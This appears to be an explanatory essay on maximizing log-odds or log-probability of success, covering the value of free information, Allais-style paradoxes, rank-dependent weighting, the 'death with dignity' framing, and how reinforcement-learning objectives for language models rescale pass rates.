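# Maximizing Log-Odds or Log-Probability of Success: Aversion to Information, Broken Plans and Sound Uses

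## Success chances, log-odds and the value of information

Many projects, such as launching a rocket into orbit or answering an exam question, either succeed or fail. The probability that such a project succeeds is its success chance, p. According to the standard theory of rational choice, someone who cares only about success should pick whatever makes p largest. Some people, and some methods for training AI systems, instead maximize a transform of the success chance, meaning an increasing function f(p) such as the logarithm of p or the log-odds.

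Because f increases with p, maximizing f(p) and maximizing p lead to the same choice when each option has a single known chance of success. The choices can differ when the agent might learn something before it acts. Depending on where f enters the calculation, an agent that maximizes f(p) may prefer not to see a free report, while an agent that maximizes p never has a reason to avoid one.

### Odds and log-odds

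The odds of success are p/(1−p), where p is the chance of success and 1−p is the chance of failure. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Natural logarithms give log-odds in nats and base-2 logarithms give them in bits, so adding one bit doubles the odds.

| Success chance | Odds | Log-odds (nats) | Log-odds (bits) | ln p (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 | −9.96 | −6.91 |
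| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 | −6.63 | −4.61 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 6.63 | −0.010 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.91 | 9.96 | −0.001 |

Moving from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.31 nats of log-odds, and so does moving from 99% to 99.9%. Both steps are 0.9 percentage points, but a step of the same size from 50% to 50.9% adds only 0.036 nats, about a sixty-fourth as much. The last column shows where log-probability differs from log-odds. The two are almost equal when the probability is near zero, but log-probability flattens out near certainty, where the step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a hundredth of a nat.

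The graph of success chance p against log-odds x is the S-shaped logistic curve p = 1/(1+e^(−x)), which has slope p(1−p). Raising the log-odds by 0.1 nats adds about 2.5 percentage points to a 50% chance of success, but only about 0.01 points to a 0.1% chance.

Statisticians like log-odds because a given piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds of a hypothesis, whatever they were before. This makes log-odds convenient for tracking beliefs, but using them for that is different from trying to maximize them.

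### Expected utility and independence

The expected utility rule ranks options by the probability-weighted average of the values of their outcomes, where the values come from the agent's own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. Her preferences determine the relative distances between the utilities, but the choice of zero and unit is arbitrary.

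A project either succeeds, with probability p, or fails. If failure has utility 0 and success has utility 1, the expected utility is p × 1 + (1−p) × 0 = p. Any other pair of utilities gives a·p + b, which is linear in p, so no choice of utilities for the two outcomes produces log p or log-odds.

That straight line depends on the independence axiom, the assumption that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never reverses their ranking. For example, suppose plan A has a 40% chance of success and plan B has a 30% chance. If a fair coin decides whether the agent gets its chosen plan or a third plan with a 90% chance, the overall chances become 65% with A and 60% with B. A still ranks higher because the third plan adds the same amount to both chances.

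People do not always choose this way. In a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, there are a hundred numbered tickets. One option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the sure $2,400. When the prize on those 66 tickets is cut to nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble on $2,500. The change is the same in both options, so the switch violates independence, and no assignment of utilities to the prizes fits both choices. Many people see nothing irrational in switching, so the axiom still has critics.

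John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent behaves as an expected-utility maximizer if and only if it can compare all lotteries, ranks them without cycles, responds continuously to probabilities and obeys the independence axiom. Their framework also assumes reduction, which means treating a two-stage lottery, whose first stage determines which gamble the agent plays second, as the single lottery obtained by multiplying out the probabilities.

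### Concave and convex functions

A function is concave if its value at an average is at least the average of its values, and convex if its value at an average is at most that. (The general inequality, for any number of points and weights, carries the name of Jensen.)

The logarithm is concave. Success chances of 1% and 99% average 50%, but their logarithms average −2.31 nats, which is below the logarithm of 50%, −0.69 nats. The square is convex, so the order reverses. The squares of 0.01 and 0.99 average 0.49, which is above 0.5², or 0.25.

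Log-odds are concave in probability below 50% and convex above it. The midpoint between 1% and 50% is 25.5%, which has log-odds of −1.07, well above the average of the two endpoints' log-odds, −2.30. The midpoint between 50% and 99% is 74.5%, which has log-odds of 1.07, well below the endpoints' average of 2.30. So an agent that averages log-odds can dislike a spread of chances below 50% and like one above it.

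### Why free information never hurts an expected-utility agent

Suppose a team must choose between two methods for a project. The steady method has a 50% chance of success in all conditions. The bold method has a 90% chance if conditions are good and a 10% chance if they are bad, and the team thinks there is a 40% chance that conditions are good. The bold method's overall chance of success is therefore 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%, so the team picks the steady method and has a 50% chance.

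The team can then run a free test of whether conditions are good or bad. The test is right 80% of the time in either case. Each entry in the two right-hand columns is the probability that the test gives that column's result and the project succeeds.

| Test result | Probability of result | With bold | With steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 44% | 30% | 22% |
| "Bad" | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Total | 100% | 42% | 50% |

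Without the test, the team has to commit to one column, and the best total is 50%. With the test, the team can take the better entry in each row, bold after "good" and steady after "bad", for a total of 30% + 28% = 58%. The value of information is how much better an agent rates its situation if it can see a signal before choosing. Here that value is eight percentage points.

The general proof follows the table.

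1. Take the action that is best without the signal. The agent could look at the signal and then do that action anyway, and its total would be exactly what it had without looking.
2. In each row, the best entry is at least as large as the entry for that action.
3. Add up the rows. The sum of the best entries is at least the best column total.

Let S(k,a) be the probability that the signal gives result k and action a then succeeds. The claim is that Σₖ maxₐ S(k,a) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ S(k,a). With more than two outcomes, the same inequality holds with probability-weighted utilities in place of success probabilities. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the signal to a government's freedom to set a separate tax regime for each state. Choosing the best regime for each state does at least as well in total as imposing any single regime on all of them.

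The gain is zero when the same action is best, or tied for best, after every result. If the test were right only 60% of the time, a "good" result would raise the probability of good conditions to exactly 50%. The two methods would then tie, so the team could choose steady whatever the result, and the test would neither raise nor lower the team's chance of success.

The statistician I. J. Good published the theorem in a three-page note in 1967 to answer the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a close forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and points to an independent proof in Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s in two manuscript pages that he never published.

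Ramsey's version relied on convexity, and so does the picture Skyrms draws in *The Value of Knowledge*. Each action's success chance can be drawn as a line against the probability of good conditions. Steady is flat at 50%, and bold rises from 10% to 90%. An agent free to choose gets the higher of the two, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex. A signal spreads the agent's beliefs without changing their average. The test moves the probability of good conditions to about 73% or 14%, and these average to 40% when weighted by how often each result occurs. Because the upper edge is convex, its average height over the possible later beliefs is never below its height at the present belief. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, defines the value of information as the amount by which that average exceeds the present height.

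The statistician David Blackwell compared signals with each other rather than with no signal. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used an existing definition by which one experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any expected losses attainable with the second are attainable with the first. He showed that this holds whenever one could imitate the second experiment by adding noise to the result of the first, but at that time he could prove the converse only for two hypotheses. Others then established the general equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof and extended the result to experiments with infinitely many outcomes. Good's theorem is the extreme case in which the second experiment reveals nothing, since one can imitate it by adding enough noise to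 hide the first result completely.

The theorem requires the information to be free in every sense, so getting it can't take time or make the agent miss other opportunities. Looking must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check. Even when these conditions hold, the theorem's guarantee is only about averages, so a tip can mislead the agent, which may later wish it had not listened.

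The agent must also expect to update correctly on the signal. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives a case where a safe action yields 0 and a risky one yields 20 in the good state and −30 in the bad one, so the risky action is worth taking only if the good state's probability is above 60%. That probability starts at 50%. An encouraging signal should raise it to about 56%, which is still below the threshold, but an agent that overreacts raises it to 62.5%, takes the risky action and loses on average. Without the signal, it would have chosen the safe action and done better. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that uncertainty alone about how one will update can make it rational to turn down free information.

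Ahmed and Salow give a stranger exception. Someone glances at a clock with sixty unmarked positions and can tell where the hand points only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the evidence leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so it makes "even" more likely when the truth is odd. The reverse happens at even positions. Offered a bet on odd and a bet on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar, this person should expect to buy the losing one after looking. The example relies on a disputed view of perception, on which people can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is.

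None of these exceptions involves a transform of the success chance. The condition that matters for transforms is that the agent ranks its prospects by expected utility. Whitmeyer cites work, going back to Peter Wakker in 1988, in which information can harm agents that rank prospects in some other way. A transform could invalidate the first step of the proof, where looking and then ignoring the result scores the same as not looking. Those scores are equal only because the success chances after each result average out to the original chance. If the agent takes the logarithm of each chance before averaging, the scores can differ.

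### Where rescaled objectives come from

Some model training methods increase a transform of the pass rate, which is the probability that a model's sampled answer to a given prompt is correct. The other prominent use of such a transform is in a proposal about how people should think.

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that humanity would almost certainly not survive the arrival of advanced AI. He suggested that his readers aim instead for "death with dignity", with dignity measured in humanity's log-odds of survival. A project that doubles a very small chance of survival earns about one bit of dignity.

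Yudkowsky's reason was the shape of the logistic curve. On its flat left end, doubling the chance of survival takes it from roughly 0% to roughly 0%, and few people can stay motivated by a gain they cannot see. In log-odds, doubling a chance of one in a hundred thousand counts for as much as going from 50% to 67%. Yet Yudkowsky also wrote that he had worked hardest when survival looked closer to an even chance, because the curve was steeper there and those times mattered more. That reasoning values gains in probability, because in log-odds each doubling of the odds counts equally anywhere on the curve.

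Given the date, many readers asked how much of this he meant. A colleague at MIRI replied in a comment and said Yudkowsky had endorsed the reply. According to the colleague, two parts were jokes: the headline, which announced the attitude as MIRI's new strategy, and the closing answer, which half pretended that everything before it was an April Fool's prank. The pessimism and the advice were sincere. Yudkowsky had found the state of mind he described motivating, and he recommended it to people who shared his outlook as a guard against wishful thinking. MIRI did not require its staff to think this way and had not given up on reducing the risk. In a separate reply, the colleague called maximizing dignity a reframing of maximizing the probability of survival.

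Others took it as a new objective. *MIRI’s Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* classes the proposal as a change of goals rather than of beliefs or psychology. The old goal was for humanity to survive the century, which either happens or doesn't. The new goal is to raise the log-odds of survival, which can take any value from minus to plus infinity. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* also reads Yudkowsky as saying that we should maximize the log-odds of survival. It accepts that claim for the sake of argument but objects to the "die with dignity" mindset, which its author finds demotivating.

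The colleague's reading is better supported, given the endorsement and Yudkowsky's remark about the steep part of the curve. On that reading, log-odds are a way to measure progress, and someone who finds that they favor a different choice than the probability of survival does should follow the probability. A person or machine whose goal was to maximize log-odds would follow the log-odds instead.

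## Reading the objective: is the chance rescaled before or after averaging?

"Maximize the log-odds of success" is an incomplete instruction when the chance of success depends on something the agent doesn't know. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of success in a good state of the world and a 0.1% chance in a bad one, and the two states are equally likely. The alternative has a 0.5% chance in either state. One agent averages the project's two chances and takes the log-odds of the result. Another takes the log-odds in each state and then averages those. Although the agents have the same beliefs and use the same transform, the first chooses the project and the second chooses the alternative.

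| Method | Project (nats) | Flat chance (nats) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A: average the chances, then take log-odds | −5.20 | −5.29 | Project |
| Reading B: take log-odds in each state, then average | −5.75 | −5.29 | Flat chance |

The project's overall chance of success is 0.55%, so about 55 out of 10,000 such projects would succeed, compared with 50 under the flat chance. The agent on reading B chooses the flat chance and so gives up about five successes.

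In a third reading, C, the agent treats f(p) as an amount to weigh against costs or add up over several projects. The size of f(p) then matters, as well as how it ranks the options.

### Reading A: transforming the overall chance

Let πₛ be the probability of state s, and pₛ(a) the chance that action a succeeds in that state. The overall chance of success is P(a) = Σₛ πₛ pₛ(a). Under reading A, the agent picks the action with the largest f(P(a)).

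This is harmless because f is increasing. If P(a) is greater than P(b), then f(P(a)) is greater than f(P(b)), and if the two chances are equal, so are the two scores. Ranking actions by f(P) therefore gives the same order as ranking them by P, and the best action is the same whether f is the logarithm, the log-odds or the cube. Statisticians rely on this when they maximize the logarithm of a likelihood instead of the likelihood itself, because sums are easier to handle than products.

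The same argument applies to information. A plan for using a signal specifies an action for each possible result, and the plan has an overall chance of success. The free test in the earlier example raised the team's chance from 50% to 58%, or from 0 to 0.32 nats in log-odds. Another transform would give a different number, but it could not turn the gain into a loss. The agent also doesn't have to commit to the plan in advance, because once it has seen the result, the action with the highest f(p) is the one with the highest updated chance, which is the action the best plan already specified.

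Two mistakes can undermine this in practice. The first is using a transform that stops increasing somewhere. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so a programmer might cap them at, say, −5 and +5 nats. A cap at −5 gives every chance below about 0.67% the same score, so the agent would be indifferent between the project and the flat chance.

The second slip is easier to miss. An agent that always acts on f of its overall chance of success may decide whether to run a test by predicting its log-odds after each possible result and averaging them. This applies f before averaging, so the agent has switched to reading B even though f is unchanged. To stay on reading A, it has to calculate its overall chance of success if it runs the test, then apply f to that chance.

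### Reading B: averaging the transformed chances

On reading B, the score of an action is Σₛ πₛ f(pₛ(a)). This has the form of an expected utility, but with the chance of success where the outcome should be. The agent behaves as if a 1% chance were itself a prize, worth f(1%), whether or not the project later succeeds.

Log-odds are concave below 50%, so the spread between 1% and 0.1% lowers the project's score. Its mean log-odds are −5.75, the same as for a flat chance of about 0.32%. The agent would therefore swap the project for any flat chance above 0.32%, and at worst it would give up more than two fifths of its real chance of success.

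A reader raised this objection, with the same numbers, in a 2022 comment on Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post. The reader called the objective interesting but incoherent, since it doesn't fit von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, and warned that it could lead people to avoid learning facts about their chances of survival. The comment contains two mistakes, but neither undermines the argument. The reader attributed the problem to the logarithm being convex, when it is concave, and computed log-probabilities but called them log-odds, which makes almost no difference at chances this small. The reader also gave a solution, which is to judge policies by their overall chance at the moment of choice. This is reading A, and the reader noted that it amounts to maximizing the probability of success.

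Anyone using reading B also has to decide which uncertainties count as states, a question raised in the comment. Perhaps uncertainty about a mathematical fact, which enough calculation would settle, should count differently from uncertainty about a quantum event. An objective written on reading B has to list the states, because the choice changes the score. Suppose the 1% chance in the good state is itself an average of two equally likely cases, 1.9% and 0.1%. An agent that counts these cases as separate states gets mean log-odds of −6.17 for the project instead of −5.75, although its overall chance is still 0.55%. If the agent keeps dividing until each state settles whether the project succeeds, every chance becomes 0% or 100%. The log-odds are then minus or plus infinity, and their average is undefined.

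Reading B can also change which problem an agent works on, even when no signal is available. Suppose a team thinks its situation is equally likely to be hopeful, with a 50% chance of success, or grim, with a 0.1% chance. It can choose a plan that adds 0.5 nats of log-odds only in the hopeful case or one that adds 1 nat only in the grim case.

| Plan | Gain in mean log-odds | Gain in overall chance |
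|---|---|---|
| Helps if hopeful | 0.25 nats | 6.1 points |
| Helps if grim | 0.50 nats | 0.09 points |

An agent averaging log-odds picks the second plan, which lowers its chance of success by about six percentage points. Someone who cares about the probability of success has good reason to prepare for the possibility that things are better than they look, because effort changes the probability more in that case. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post thought this reason disappears when success is measured in log-odds. That is true on reading B, but on reading A the agent takes the log-odds of the overall chance, and the first plan still scores much higher.

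### Reading C: treating f(p) as an amount

Suppose an agent maximizes its log-odds of success minus its costs in millions of dollars. Doubling the odds always adds 0.69 nats, so the agent will pay up to $690,000 to raise its chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the same to raise it from 50% to 67%. The second step adds about 167 times as much probability, so someone who put a fixed dollar value on success would pay about 167 times as much for it.

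Replacing log-odds with twice the log-odds doubles what the agent will pay here, whereas it changes nothing on reading A. A person who writes such an objective is choosing an exchange rate between probability and money at every probability, including the rate at which the agent will pay for a signal, and should check those rates at a few probabilities before accepting them.

Adding f(p) over several projects raises a related problem. Suppose a funder can raise one project's chance of success from 1% to 2% or another's from 50% to 60%. The first adds 0.70 nats of log-odds and the second adds 0.41, so a funder who sums log-odds picks the first. But the second adds ten times as much to the expected number of successes. Training methods that average a transform of the pass rate over many prompts involve the same kind of tradeoff.

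The sum makes sense if the projects are independent stages of one mission and all of them must work. The chance that the mission succeeds is then the product of the separate chances, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so maximizing the sum of log-probabilities is reading A applied to the whole mission. In the funder's case, going from 1% to 2% doubles the chance that both projects succeed, from 0.5% to 1%, while the other option raises it only to 0.6%. If the projects are separate and each success is worth the same, the funder should maximize the sum of the plain probabilities instead.

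Sums of log-odds are harder to justify. For independent projects, the sum is the logarithm of a ratio, the chance that all succeed divided by the chance that all fail. This ratio corresponds to no obvious goal.

Reading C can occur with f outside or inside the average over states. With f inside, the agent also has all the problems of reading B. With f outside, a free signal can't hurt an agent that can commit to a plan in advance, since it could plan to ignore the result. An agent that can't commit may have a reason not to look at the signal. A bad result can move its chance to the low end of the scale, where a small gain in probability is worth many nats, and it may then spend money it would not have wanted to spend beforehand.

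### Why two outcomes hide what three can reveal

Reading A is harmless only when the project has just two possible results. Economists and psychologists who studied gambles for money found out what happens with three results.

*Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (Starmer, 2000) gives a version of the Allais puzzle with larger prizes than the earlier one. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

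Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of 1, and $5 million has an unknown utility v. Preferring the certain million means that 1 > 0.89 + 0.1v, so v must be below 1.1. Preferring the 10% chance of $5 million means that 0.1v > 0.11, so v must be above 1.1, and no value of v satisfies both conditions.

One response is to keep the utilities and transform the probabilities, using an increasing function w with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. The obvious way is to transform each prize's probability separately and add up w(probability) × utility. The psychologist Ward Edwards discussed this in the 1950s, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made it central to prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose between gambles.

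This method has a serious flaw. Let w(p) = p², and let utility equal dollars. A gamble that pays $100 or $101 with equal probability scores 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 101 = 50.25, while a certain $100 scores 100. The agent would therefore choose the certain $100 over a gamble that never pays less and sometimes pays more.

Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, shows the source of the problem by gradually lowering the top prize. The gamble scores 52.5 when that prize is $110 and 50.25 when it is $101. At $100, however, the two prizes become one prize with a probability of 1, and the score jumps to 100. This is because w(0.5) + w(0.5) is only 0.5, while w(0.5 + 0.5) is 1. If the separate weights instead add up to more than the combined one, raising the lower prize until it equals the higher one makes the score fall. According to Starmer, only w(p) =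 p, which is expected utility, avoids all such cases.

In Wakker's diagnosis, the older theories transformed the wrong probabilities. The economist John Quiggin had proposed the remedy in 1982, which is to transform the chance of getting a given prize or anything better. The weight on each prize is then the difference between two transformed chances:

weight = w(chance of this prize or better) − w(chance of something strictly better)

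These weights always add up to 1, and improving a prize never lowers the score. In the $100-or-$101 gamble with w(p) = p², the weight on $101 is 0.25 and the weight on $100 is 0.75, so the score is 100.25.

Quiggin's rule can also reproduce the Allais choices. With w(p) = p² as before and v = 2, the certain million scores 1 and the gamble against it scores 0.01 × 2 + (0.9801 − 0.01) × 1 = 0.990, so the agent takes the certain million. In the second choice, the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.0121 and the 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.02, so the agent takes the chance of $5 million. An expected-utility agent with the same v would choose the option with a chance of $5 million both times.

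Under Quiggin's rule, a project that can only succeed or fail, with utilities of 1 and 0, scores w(p), which is reading A. The agent chooses exactly as an expected-utility agent would, so the transform that produced the Allais pattern with three prizes doesn't affect choices here.

This is because, with only two outcomes, any agent that multiplies out the probabilities and prefers a higher chance of success satisfies independence, whatever f it uses. As in the earlier example of the coin and the third plan, mixing shrinks the gap between two chances of success but never reverses it.

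Starmer uses a diagram that shows the same thing. Any gamble over three fixed prizes is a point in a triangle, with the probability of the worst prize on one axis and that of the best on the other. Curves join gambles that the agent likes equally, and independence requires these curves to be straight and parallel. The two Allais choices lie along parallel lines in different parts of the triangle, so they can show whether the slope of the curves differs between those parts. With only two prizes, the triangle becomes a line and each set of equally good gambles is a single point, so there is no slope to compare.

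The two outcomes have to be the same in all the gambles, as another pattern of choice that Allais discovered shows. In Starmer's example, many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Each gamble has at most two outcomes, but together they have three: $4,000, $3,000 and nothing. Dividing every chance of winning in the first pair by four gives the second pair. This is the same as mixing each option with a 75% chance of nothing, so the switch violates independence.

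Reading B's score is a weighted average over the states, so the ranking of two projects never reverses when each is mixed with the same third project by a first-stage lottery that decides which one the agent gets. But Reading B violates reduction, which requires a two-stage gamble to score the same as the single chance obtained by multiplying out its probabilities. The agent scores "a 50% chance of 1% and a 50% chance of 0.1%" below a single 0.55% chance. Two outcomes are enough to reveal this if the agent is offered a two-stage gamble.

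Log-probability and log-odds can't be used directly as Quiggin's w, because log-probability is infinite at 0% and log-odds are infinite at both 0% and 100%. Log-odds do have the shape that Quiggin first suggested for w, concave below 50% and convex above it, so that changes near 0% and 100% count for more than changes in the middle. Later experiments have supported that general shape, though Starmer finds little support for a crossover at exactly 50%.

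### Questions to ask of a written objective

1. How many results can the project have? With a partial success in between, even a transform of overall chances can violate independence. The objective then needs a utility for each result, or at least a check with choices like those of Allais.

2. Does the objective contain an average over states or later beliefs, and is f inside it? The log-odds of an average chance are reading A, and the average of the log-odds is reading B. In code, the order of the two operations settles it. In prose, the word to look for is "expected". *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* gives the aim as maximizing "the log odds of humanity’s survival", which names one overall chance and no average. Taken literally, this is reading A, and it recommends whatever makes survival most likely. "Maximize the expected log-odds of survival" would be reading B.

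3. If f is inside the average, which uncertainties does the average cover? An objective that doesn't list them can give the same project several different scores.

4. Does the agent add f(p) to anything, or subtract anything from it? Costs and separate projects lead to reading C. Yudkowsky's bits of dignity look like a sum over projects, but they are gains on a single chance, humanity's survival. If one project raises the odds from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 and the next raises them to 4 in 1,000, the two bits add up to the total rise in log-odds. Maximizing that total is still reading A. It becomes reading C when someone asks how much money or comfort a bit is worth.

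5. Would any choice change if plain p replaced f(p) throughout? On reading A none would, so whoever wrote the objective should be willing to make the replacement. If they object, ask for a pair of options that the two versions rank differently, and whether they really want the one with the lower chance of success.

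## Working out what the objective charges for information

To work out whether an agent on reading B will accept a free signal, let p be its overall chance of success now, P(k) the probability that the signal gives result k, and pₖ its chance after that result. If the agent doesn't look, its score is f(p). If it looks and then carries on as before, its average score is Σₖ P(k) f(pₖ). The charge for the signal is the difference:

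charge = f(p) − Σₖ P(k) f(pₖ)

If the charge is positive, the agent would rather not see a signal that won't change what it does, and if the charge is negative, it would give something up to see one. When f(p) = p, the charge is always zero, because the probabilities of success the agent might hold after the signal average out to the one it holds now.

The running example is the earlier project, with a 1% chance of success in the good state and 0.1% in the bad one. Learning the state lowers the agent's log-odds from −5.20 to an average of −5.75. This is a loss of 0.55 nats, or 0.80 bits, even though the project's overall chance of success is still 55 in 10,000.

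The penalty applies only to news about things that the agent would otherwise average over before applying f. Some objectives apply f in each state, good or bad, and then average the results, whether or not the agent knows which state holds. An agent with such an objective scores the project at −5.75 either way, so it incurs no penalty for learning the state. The agents in the examples below instead apply f to their overall chance of success, given what they know at the time.

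### Curvature and the sign of the charge

By Jensen's inequality, the charge is never negative if f is concave and never positive if f is convex. A negative second derivative makes f concave, and a positive one makes it convex.

The second derivative also gives the approximate size of the charge for a weak signal. Near p,

f(pₖ) ≈ f(p) + f′(p)(pₖ − p) + ½ f″(p)(pₖ − p)²

Averaging over the results removes the middle term, because the later chances average to p. This leaves

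charge ≈ −½ f″(p) × (variance of pₖ)

For ln p, the second derivative is −1/p², so the penalty for information is about half the variance of pₖ/p. This penalty depends only on relative changes, so a signal that moves a 0.55% chance up or down by 0.09 percentage points incurs the same penalty as one that moves a 55% chance up or down by 9 points.

Suppose a test of the state in the running example is equally accurate in both states. Under log-odds, the penalties for this information are as follows.

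| Accuracy of test | Chance after "good" | Chance after "bad" | Charge (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.64% | 0.46% | 0.014 |
| 80% | 0.82% | 0.28% | 0.138 |
| 100% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.553 |

The approximation works well for the weakest test but gives only 0.33 nats for the perfect one. Using log p instead of log-odds would change each of these charges by less than 0.0001 nats.

Several transforms worth checking come from methods for training language models on questions with right and wrong answers. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that rejection sampling, which trains a model on its own correct answers, increases a quantity close to the logarithm of the pass rate p. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, increases approximately arcsin√p, and a variant comes close to log-odds. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling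 Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, study pass@k, the chance 1−(1−p)^k that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. The last row of the table is −log(1−p), which in base 10 counts the nines in a probability such as 99.9%.

| Transform | Second derivative | Shape | Attitude to news that changes no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | Straight | Indifferent |
| ln p | −1/p² | Concave | Avoids it |
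| Log-odds | (2p−1)/(p²(1−p)²) | Concave below 50%, convex above | Avoids it if every later chance is below 50%, seeks it if every one is above |
| arcsin√p | (2p−1)/(4(p(1−p))^(3/2)) | Concave below 50%, convex above | Same as log-odds |
| 1−(1−p)^k, k > 1 | −k(k−1)(1−p)^(k−2) | Concave | Avoids it |
| −ln(1−p) | 1/(1−p)² | Convex | Seeks it |

The last column describes an agent that averages f over its own later beliefs. The training methods average f over prompts, so the table doesn't imply that a model trained this way will avoid information.

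The rows for ln p and pass@k are related because the charge under ln p is the sum of the pass@k charges, each divided by k. This follows from the expansion ln p = −Σₖ (1−p)^k/k, where (1−p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this expansion. The first term of the sum of charges is zero because pass@1 is just p, so all the aversion comes from the later terms.

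For k = 2 the transform is p + p(1−p). The added term is zero at 0% and 100% and largest at 50%. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) count every concave function that is zero at certainty as a valid measure of uncertainty, meaning that in some decision problem it equals the loss from not knowing the truth. So an agent maximizing this transform values its own uncertainty as well as success. Before the agent acts on a signal, the signal lowers the expected value of the transform by exactly the uncertainty it removes on average. Log-probability can't be split into the probability of success plus a measure of uncertainty, because it is minus infinity at zero.

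With pass@k, some of the apparent aversion to information can come from an arithmetic mistake. Suppose a team makes 100 attempts at the running project, all in the same unknown state. Putting the average chance of success per attempt, 0.55%, into the formula gives a 42.4% chance of at least one success. But the attempts are independent only once the state is fixed, so the correct figure is the average of 63.4% in the good state and 9.5% in the bad one, or 36.5%. Learning the state seems to lower the chance of success by six percentage points only because the first figure was too high.

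In other cases the penalty on information reflects a real harm. *Information Greenhouse* (Chen, 2024) models patients who put off medical tests because they dread bad news. The patient's current feelings are a transform of his later prospects, and he avoids information if the transform is concave, seeks it if it is convex and is indifferent if it is linear. A patient who declines a useless test spares himself real distress, but a team that only wants its project to succeed has no such reason to avoid information.

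### The exact charge under log-probability and log-odds

The exact formulas use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same results,

KL(P‖Q) = Σₖ P(k) ln[P(k)/Q(k)]

KL(P‖Q) is the average log of the ratio P(k)/Q(k) when the results come from P. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The order of P and Q matters. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, KL(P‖Q) is 0.51 nats and KL(Q‖P) is 0.37 nats. If a result is possible under P but has zero probability under Q, KL(P‖Q) is infinite.

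Let X be the signal. For log-probability, the charge follows in three steps.

1. Bayes' rule gives the chance after result k: pₖ = p × P(k | success)/P(k).
2. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum: ln pₖ = ln p + ln[P(k | success)/P(k)].
3. Averaging over the results gives Σₖ P(k) ln pₖ = ln p − KL(P(X)‖P(X | success)).

So the penalty for observing X is KL(P(X)‖P(X | success)), which measures how much the agent's expectations about X differ from what they would be if it knew the project would succeed.

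For log-odds, result k adds ln[P(k | success)/P(k | failure)]. Averaging this over the results gives

change in mean log-odds = KL(P(X)‖P(X | failure)) − KL(P(X)‖P(X | success))

The first term is the gain from information under −ln(1−p), and the second is the loss under ln p. Both appear because log-odds are the sum of these two transforms.

In the running example, the agent gives the good state a probability of 50%. It would raise this to 90.9% if it knew that the project would succeed, and lower it to 49.8% if it knew that the project would fail. The two divergences are 0.55345 nats for success and 0.00001 for failure. When success is unlikely, an agent expects to see almost exactly what it would see if the project were going to fail. It therefore expects the signal to lower its log-odds of success on average, but not its probability of success.

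We can also work out how much each result adds to the charge. The charge is the average gap between the tangent to f at the present chance p and f itself at the later chances. For a strictly concave f, the gap is a Bregman divergence, a kind of distance measure used in statistics. Chodrow (2025), in *Equivalence of Informations Characterizes Bregman Divergences*, proves that only Bregman divergences always agree with Jensen's inequality in this way. For ln p, the gap is pₖ/p − 1 − ln(pₖ/p), which is 0.22 nats in the good state and 0.89 in the bad one. The average is 0.55, and the bad news accounts for four fifths of it.

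### Refusing a signal that would help

So far the signal has not changed any decision. If there is also a backup plan with a 0.2% chance of success in either state, an agent that knows the state will use the project in the good state and the backup in the bad one.

| Plan | Chance in good state | Chance in bad state | Overall chance | Score (mean log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look, use project | 1% | 0.1% | 0.55% | −5.20 |
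| Look, use project anyway | 1% | 0.1% | 0.55% | −5.75 |
| Look, use backup if state is bad | 1% | 0.2% | 0.60% | −5.40 |

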